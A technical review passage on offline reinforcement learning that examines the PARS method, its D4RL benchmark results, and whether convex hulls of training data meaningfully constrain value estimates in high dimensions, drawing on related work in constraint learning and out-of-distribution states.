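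The network changes when rewards are scaled. On three AntMaze datasets, 91% to 94% of units were dormant (always at zero) with unscaled rewards, compared with 54% to 58% when rewards were multiplied by c = 100. AntMaze rewards are sparse, which makes unscaled values small. For example, if the only reward is 1, at a goal 500 steps away, and the discount is 0.995, the value is about 0.08. Arriving one step later reduces it by about 0.0004. With c = 10,000, that difference becomes about 4.

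To show the effect on unseen inputs, the team trained networks on points within 0.5 of the centre of a square, where the value was c times the distance from the centre. Without layer normalisation, the predictions rose steeply outside the circle. With it, they rose less, and when c was 100 they fell well below the values in the data. The kernel between a point at the edge of the data and the region outside also became smaller.

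But if the formula also holds outside the circle, the true values there are higher than any in the data, so the low predictions are wrong. ReLU networks can even extrapolate the distance from the centre in principle, since it is linear along every ray from the origin. The test confirms that scaling makes the network more pessimistic outside the data, as PARS requires, but not that it makes the network more accurate.

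Scaling helps only when the targets are positive. If every recorded action has a negative value, unseen actions that stay near zero look best. HEDGER had the same problem with a fixed default of 0. The team acknowledges this and suggests making the rewards positive overall, but that can change the task. For example, if the reward is -1 per step until the agent reaches the goal and the episode ends, adding 2 to every reward makes it +1 per step, so the agent gets more reward by taking longer.

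### A penalty on impossible actions

The other change is a penalty on actions that the machine cannot perform. PARS adds the term

α · (Q(s, a) − Q_min)²

to the training loss for such actions. Q_min is c · r_min/(1 − γ), where r_min is the smallest reward, so no policy can have a lower value if the task never ends. When the allowed range is −1 to 1, PARS draws every coordinate of the penalised action from between 100 and 200 or between −200 and −100. In AntMaze, it uses distances ten times as large.

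Layer normalisation helps explain how a penalty on distant actions can affect values near the data. As an action grows in a fixed direction, its contribution to the first hidden layer outweighs the state's, and normalisation removes the growth in size. The normalised layer therefore approaches fixed values, and the network's output levels off. The penalty pulls this level down to Q_min, so the output has to fall somewhere between the data and the penalised actions.

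The estimate could rise all the way to the action limit of 1 and start falling only at 5, outside the allowed range, in which case the policy would still go to the limit. The team measured the highest-valued actions for networks with and without layer normalisation, but not for the complete algorithm. Repeating the measurement with scaled rewards and the penalty would show whether the decline usually starts within the allowed range.

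Moving the penalised actions closer to the allowed range does not solve this problem. Scores fell, probably because the penalty also lowered the values of actions that the robot can perform. Scores also depend on the penalty's weight, α. On one medium-sized maze, PARS scored 72.5 with α at 0.0001, between 91 and 92 with α from 0.001 to 0.1, and 40.5 with α at 1.

The team also proves that an idealised version of the backup converges. This version uses the ordinary backup for recorded state-action pairs, averages the backups of the k nearest recorded pairs for unseen pairs inside the hull, and returns Q_min outside the hull. It is a contraction for the same reason as Gordon's averagers. But PARS itself does not search for neighbours or directly penalise possible actions outside the hull. The proof also uses the hull of state-action pairs, while the argument for the algorithm uses the actions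 recorded in a single state. The proof therefore gives little evidence about whether the real algorithm converges.

### Benchmark scores

The team tested PARS on 28 D4RL datasets with five random seeds each. The table compares its average scores with those of four other methods. SAC-N trains many Q-networks and uses the lowest of their estimates. ReBRAC is a later refinement of TD3+BC.

| Method | AntMaze (8 datasets) | Robot hand (8) | Locomotion (12) |
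|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 20.5 | 64.7 | 58.2 |
| IQL | 50.7 | 69.3 | 59.9 |
| SAC-N | 0.0 | 22.0 | 76.3 |
| ReBRAC | 60.6 | 75.0 | 71.0 |
| PARS | 81.6 | 79.9 | 77.3 |

PARS has its largest lead over other general-purpose methods in AntMaze Ultra, the biggest maze. It scored 66.4 and 51.4 on the two datasets, while the best scores among the ten others were 22.4 and 14.2. The PARS team had to run and tune those methods itself because the original papers had not used these datasets. GCPC, a method designed for reaching goals, scored 56.6 and 54.6, behind PARS on the first dataset and slightly ahead on the second.

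PARS scores only one point higher than SAC-N on the locomotion datasets, though SAC-N doesn't use a hull. PARS also trains several Q-networks, four in AntMaze and ten on the other tasks, and its policy maximises the lowest estimate. This makes PARS hard to compare with SQOG, which averaged 70.7 on the same kinds of locomotion data with two networks. The extra networks made little difference in AntMaze but improved results elsewhere.

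The team says the additional networks can correct wrong values for unseen actions inside the hull. A single network's interpolation was therefore not always reliable enough there, even though PARS is motivated mainly by problems outside the hull.

PARS's results depend less on tuning than SQOG's do. The team chose from about ten combinations of settings for each dataset. With a single combination for all eight mazes, PARS still averaged 78.2, only 3.4 points lower.

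### Where the improvement comes from

When the team added the components separately, the penalty helped at small reward scales but had less effect at large ones. With layer normalisation, scores rose as the reward scale increased, and adding the penalty raised them further.

A test with IQL shows that lower values outside the hull cannot explain the whole improvement. IQL trains only on recorded actions, so the values of unseen actions don't directly affect it. Yet layer normalisation and multiplying rewards by 1,000 improved its scores on all three mazes tested.

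| Maze | IQL | With scaling and layer normalisation | With the penalty as well | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, diverse | 66.5 | 83.0 | 81.1 | 89.9 |
| Large, play | 45.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 | 84.8 |
| Ultra, play | 13.3 | 36.6 | 37.3 | 66.4 |

The team suggests that the changes give the recorded actions more accurate values. Scaling also enlarges the differences between those values, so IQL focuses more on copying the better recorded actions. The experiment does not separate these two effects. The penalty changed IQL's scores by less than two points, as expected if it works only through unseen actions.

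PARS scores higher than the improved IQL, especially in the larger mazes. This may be because PARS can use unseen actions, but it also trains its policy differently.

The low values outside the data did not prevent further learning once the agent could act in the environment. After 300,000 steps, PARS scored about 86 on both AntMaze Ultra datasets, and the next best methods scored 21.3 and 40.0. Removing the penalty during this phase made training unstable, even though an online agent can correct its overestimates.

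## How often a hull contains new data in high dimensions

DOGE, SQOG and PARS all assume that a learned value function is more reliable inside the hull of the data than outside it. This assumption is little help if almost nothing the agent encounters falls inside the hull. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that this is normal in machine learning. They claim that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new data point almost never lies in the hull of the old ones.

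### How many points a hull needs

Their first theorem is about N independent random points, spread uniformly over a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that one more such point falls in the hull supposedly tends to 1 if N is above

2^(d/2) / d

and to 0 if N is below it.

In D4RL, a state-action pair for the HalfCheetah or Walker2d robot has 23 dimensions (17 for the state and 6 for the action), and the formula gives a threshold of about 130 points. A pair for the simulated hand that twirls a pen has 69 dimensions (45 for the state and 24 for the action), and the threshold is about 350 million. The datasets hold roughly a million transitions, so the hull should contain nearly every new pair from the two robots and almost none from the hand.

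The conclusion about the robots is wrong because it relies on a theorem that misstates the cited 1988 result. That result concerns the probability that at least one of the N points lies in the hull of the others, which is much higher than the probability that one particular new point lies in the hull of the N points. Similarly, among 23 people, two probably share a birthday, but a 24th person has only about a 6% chance of sharing one with any of them.

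Brazitikos, Giannopoulos and Pafis (2022), in *Threshold for the expected measure of random polytopes*, study the right quantity, the share of the distribution that the hull of N random points contains on average. For a ball, this share jumps from nearly 0 to nearly 1 when the natural logarithm of N passes about

(d + 1)/2 · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 2/d).

The formula gives about 10¹⁶ points in 23 dimensions and 10⁶³ in 69. Its error term could shift these numbers by several orders of magnitude, but a million points is far too few either way.

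A ball in many dimensions has most of its volume near the surface. In 23 dimensions, half the volume lies in the outer 3% of the radius. A point is outside the hull whenever a flat cut can separate it from all the data, and near the surface a cut can slice off a cap so small that it probably contains no data. Dyer, Furedi and McDiarmid (1992) turn this into a bound in *Volumes Spanned by Random Points in the Hypercube*. Among all cuts with the query point on one side, let q be the smallest probability that a random data point falls on that side. The hull of N data points then contains the query with probability at most N · q. Averaged over a 23-dimensional ball, this bound gives a new point less than a 1% chance of falling in the hull of a million others.

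The number of points needed depends strongly on how the data are distributed. Dyer and colleagues found that the hull starts to fill a d-dimensional cube at about 2.136^d points if the data are uniform over the cube, and at about 1.213^d if every point is a random corner.

| Where the data lie | Points needed in 23 dimensions | Points needed in 69 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform in a ball | about 10¹⁶ | about 10⁶³ |
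| Uniform in a cube | about 38 million | about 6 × 10²² |
| Random corners of a cube | about 85 | about 610,000 |

All of these are limits for large d, so at 23 dimensions they are only rough guides.

### Images, features and robot data

Balestriero and colleagues also tested three standard collections of real images. They cropped the images to their central pixels or shrank them, then measured the share of test images that fell in the hull of the training images. That share dropped exponentially as the number of pixels grew, and was negligible long before the images reached full size.

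They then repeated the count with learned features, the 512 numbers the image-recognition network ResNet18 computes before its final decision. The table shows the share of test images inside the hull for 10, 20 or 30 of these features, picked at random.

| Training images | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 50,000 handwritten digits | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR, 50,000 small photographs | 92% | 21% | 0% |
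| ImageNet, 1 million photographs | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Leaving out features can move a point into the hull but never out of it, so the shares of points inside the hull can't be higher with all 512 features. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) had already reported that test images lie well outside the training hull in pixels, in wavelets (another way of encoding images) and in learned features.

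The ImageNet row is a better guide to the robots than the formula for a ball. With a million points and 20 features, about a quarter of the test images were inside the hull. But 23 dimensions is in the range where this share falls quickly, so a small difference between datasets could change it a lot.

How often a hull contains new data depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. When Balestriero and colleagues placed random points in a four-dimensional flat space, adding further dimensions around it did not change how many points were needed for the hull to contain new data. When the points lay on a one-dimensional path that bent through all the dimensions, the number needed again grew exponentially with the number of dimensions. A circle shows why, since it is a one-dimensional curve but no point on it is a weighted average of other points on it.

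Robot data are neither uniform nor independent, which could raise or lower the share of new points that fall inside the hull. Physics links joint angles, speeds and torques, so the data may lie close to a flat space with fewer than 23 dimensions, which would raise the share. A few violent movements can also raise it by stretching the hull. But a million transitions may come from only a thousand or so runs, and neighbouring transitions within a run are nearly identical, so they cover less than a million independent points would. The linear programme for hull membership could measure the share for a given dataset, provided the test points came from runs not used to build the hull.

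High dimensions can also limit which actions the hull of state-action pairs permits. If a recorded state s is not a weighted average of other recorded states, any weighted average of pairs that produces s must put all its weight on pairs recorded in s. The hull therefore permits only averages of the actions recorded in that state, which usually means a single action. With 17 or 45 state dimensions, a large share of the recorded states may be like this. In these states, the hull of pairs permits no more actions than the per-state hull it was meant to replace, and any other actions that SQOG's theory allows come from the neighbourhood around the hull.

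### Whether membership predicts accuracy

Balestriero and colleagues conclude that a model's behaviour inside the hull barely affects how well it generalises, because new samples almost never fall there. Networks still classify images very accurately, so a sample being outside the hull is not enough to make the prediction bad.

This is convincing for images, but it applies poorly to a policy's actions. Test images come from the same source as the training images, and nobody selects them for the errors the network makes on them. A policy that maximises the estimates does select for such errors, so a network can do well on typical points outside the hull and still be badly wrong at the point the policy chooses.

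Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes the measurement. For image classifiers with 128 units in the last hidden layer, he trained a second network to compress that layer's activity into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. Eight numbers, or even four, were enough to keep the classifiers' accuracy. In the compressed space, the vast majority of test images were inside the convex hull of the training images.

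With tens of thousands of points in four dimensions, almost any test point would be inside the hull, so this result comes largely from the compression. As a warning, Balestriero and colleagues used eight popular methods to draw the corners of a high-dimensional cube in two dimensions. Many corners appeared in the middle of the others, even though no corner of a cube lies in the hull of the rest.

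For a value function, the uncompressed layer is also the more relevant one. A Q-network's output is usually a linear function of its last hidden layer, so if the features of an unseen action lie in the hull of the recorded features, its estimated value can't exceed the highest estimate at a recorded pair. This is the same argument that made the hull safe in the one-state problem, and it holds exactly for a deep network. It doesn't hold in the compressed space, because the output is not a linear function of the compressed features. However, the measurements with 30 image features suggest that few new points would fall inside the hull in a layer of 256 units.

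Bonnasse-Gahot also found, more importantly for offline learning, that hull membership had no obvious relation to accuracy, but the network was more likely to classify a test image correctly the closer it was to a training image. This pattern was stronger in better models. PRDC and DMG also limit the distance to recorded actions.

### When the hull of the actions excludes nothing

PARS uses a hull of actions alone, and so do Yang and colleagues, who pool the actions from nearby states. Such a hull can have the opposite problem and exclude no actions at all. The hand that twirls a pen has 24 action dimensions, so its action range is a cube with 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) corners. If the recorded actions include every corner, their hull is the whole range.

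Far fewer corners are enough. The formula of Dyer and colleagues gives about 100 random corners in 24 dimensions. Their proof uses more, by a factor that grows with the square of the dimension, but this is still only tens of thousands. A dataset of a million transitions could easily contain that many if the behaviour policy often pushed its motors to their limits.

Measurements of recorded actions in the PARS paper suggest that some policies choose actions at or near the corners of the action range, where every motor's torque is at a limit. If many of the recorded actions are there, their hull contains nearly every combination of torques, including combinations that no run came close to. Pooling actions from fewer states makes the hull smaller, but six motors give only 64 corners, so a small pool can still include most of them.

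For the same dataset, the hull of state-action pairs can therefore permit almost no unseen actions while the hull of pooled actions permits nearly all of them.

### Optimising over a learned model

Researchers outside reinforcement learning have used the hull for a closely related problem. In constraint learning, an optimiser searches for the best decision according to a model learned from data, such as the prices with the highest predicted profit. Like a policy that maximises a Q-function, the optimiser tends to find decisions whose value the model overestimates. A validity domain is an added constraint that keeps the search near the data.

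*An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (Zhu and Burer, 2025) traces the hull version to Courrieu, who proposed it for neural networks in 1994. In political science, *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2006) recommends a hull test for "what if" questions. If the imagined case lies outside the hull of the observed ones, the answer can depend heavily on the choice of statistical model, and the data give little basis for choosing one.

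Maragno and colleagues later proposed enlarging the hull to include every point within a distance ε, as SQOG's CHN does. Zhu and Burer cite Balestriero and colleagues' argument to justify the enlargement, because a plain hull may be too cautious in high dimensions.

Their own proposal, the extended hull, makes the hull stricter. Let f₁, …, fₙ be the outcomes observed at the data points x₁, …, xₙ, and let f̂ be the learned model. In the simplest case, a decision x passes if

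(x, f̂(x)) = λ₁(x₁, f₁) + … + λₙ(xₙ, fₙ), with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and λ₁ + … + λₙ = 1.

Both the decision and the prediction must be weighted averages of what was observed. The lower edge of the region where this holds is the interpolated cost P that Rosolia and Borrelli use in linear control.

Zhu and Burer illustrate the extended hull with the function (x − 1.75)² and data at x = 1, 1.75, 2.25 and 3. The model is a straight line, 0.5x − 0.406, and the task is to find the lowest value. The plain hull runs from 1 to 3, so the optimiser picks x = 1, where the model predicts 0.09 but the true value is 0.56. The extended hull rules this out, because the only weighted average of the data at x = 1 is the observed value, 0.56. The optimiser then picks x = 1.375, where the model predicts 0.28 and the true value is 0.14. The error falls from 0.47 to 0.14. The example also shows that an optimiser can exploit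 a model's error without leaving the plain hull.

In their main experiments, Zhu and Burer used seven test functions with 2 to 10 inputs, three kinds of model and 500 to 1,500 data points. They compared the hulls with a box, which only keeps each input between its lowest and highest recorded values, and with an isolation forest, which uses decision trees to exclude outliers. For uniform data, the table shows the prediction error at the chosen decision relative to the error with the box. The solve times are for neural networks.

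| Validity domain | Error, middle of the seven functions | Range over the seven functions | Median solve time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Hull | 0.87 | 0.61–1.00 | 0.23 |
| Isolation forest | 0.90 | 0.25–1.47 | 24.24 |
| Extended hull | 0.41 | 0.09–1.02 | 0.39 |
| Extended hull, enlarged by 5% | 0.44 | 0.30–1.89 | 0.45 |
| Extended hull, enlarged by 10% | 0.82 | 0.48–1.88 | 0.46 |

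The plain hull was only modestly better than the box. Enlarging the extended hull by 5% of the diameter of the allowed range raised the error on five of the seven functions. On Beale, the error rose from 0.09 to 0.83. But the chosen decision was often closer to the true optimum, because the optimiser had more room to search. Zhu and Burer didn't enlarge the plain hull, so their results don't directly test the CHN.

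The plain hull did much better in a test with 20 inputs, where it cut the error to 9% of the box's error, and the extended hull cut it to 1%. With at most 1,500 points in 20 dimensions, new samples would rarely fall in the hull, but confining the optimiser to it still helped, so a hull can be a useful limit even if it contains few new points. However, the test favoured the hull because the data were centred on the true optimum, whereas data from a behaviour policy may never come near the best actions.

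In a case study on avocado prices, the optimiser behaved much like the value-maximising policies that the PARS team studied. Without a validity domain, it set the price at the upper limit of $2 in seven of eight regions and predicted a weekly profit of $45.8 million. The box lowered the prediction to $39.5 million, the hull to $38.0 million and the extended hull to $32.5 million. Average revenue in a comparable week was $31.1 million. Zhu and Burer consider the lowest prediction the most reliable, but they had no true values to check it against.

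These methods would be hard to use in offline reinforcement learning for two reasons. First, a hull constraint needs one weight λᵢ for every data point. That is manageable for a single optimisation with 1,500 points, but a Q-learning algorithm with a million transitions would have to solve one at almost every update. Second, the extended hull needs observed outcomes, and a Q-function usually has only its own bootstrapped estimates. If those are inflated at the recorded actions, the extended hull will allow inflated values elsewhere.

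### States the data do not contain

All these limits concern the action, but a deployed policy also reaches new states. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) found that these states are often the larger obstacle.

"Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?" measures a policy's error, meaning how far its actions are from an expert policy's, in three sets of states: the training data, held-out data from the same source, and the states the policy reaches when it runs. The policies learned offline with IQL on six D4RL tasks, then continued learning online. In many of the tasks, only the error in the policy's own states fell as performance improved, while the other two stayed flat. The error in the policy's own states was also the best predictor of performance.

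Park and colleagues infer that current methods may already learn nearly the best policy they can in the states the data cover. The evidence comes from IQL, which never evaluates unseen actions while learning values, so it shows what limits a method that already avoids runaway overestimation. Overestimation may still be a problem for methods that do use unseen actions.

If a state lies outside the hull of the recorded states, every state-action pair that includes it lies outside the hull of the recorded pairs. The test then rejects every action equally and cannot help choose between them. DOGE had the same problem in the mazes with missing data.

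One remedy is to collect broader data. When Park and colleagues added more noise to the expert policies that gathered the data, the recorded actions got worse but the states became more varied, and performance generally improved. Another is to adjust the policy while it runs. Their simplest method takes the policy's action a in the current state and moves it a small step in the direction in which the learned value rises fastest:

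a ← a + β · (the gradient of Q(s, a) with respect to a).

The Q-function stays fixed, and β sets the size of the step. Taking this step improved on plain IQL in many of the eight tasks tested, often by a wide margin. The formula does not keep the action inside a hull, so the learned values must have been useful for at least short steps away from the policy's chosen action, even in states that were not in the data.

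Park and colleagues' comparison of ways to train the policy supports the same conclusion. They say that IQL's weighted imitation always keeps the policy's actions in the hull of the recorded ones, while TD3+BC's policy objective can move them outside it. With the same learned values, the TD3+BC objective performed as well or better in 15 of 16 settings. On data from an exploring Walker robot, it scored 191, compared with 99 for weighted imitation.

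Leaving the hull is only one possible reason. Weighted imitation also overfits when a few highly weighted actions dominate training, as Park and colleagues showed on a small maze dataset. The difference in policy training may also explain part of PARS's later lead over the improved version of IQL.
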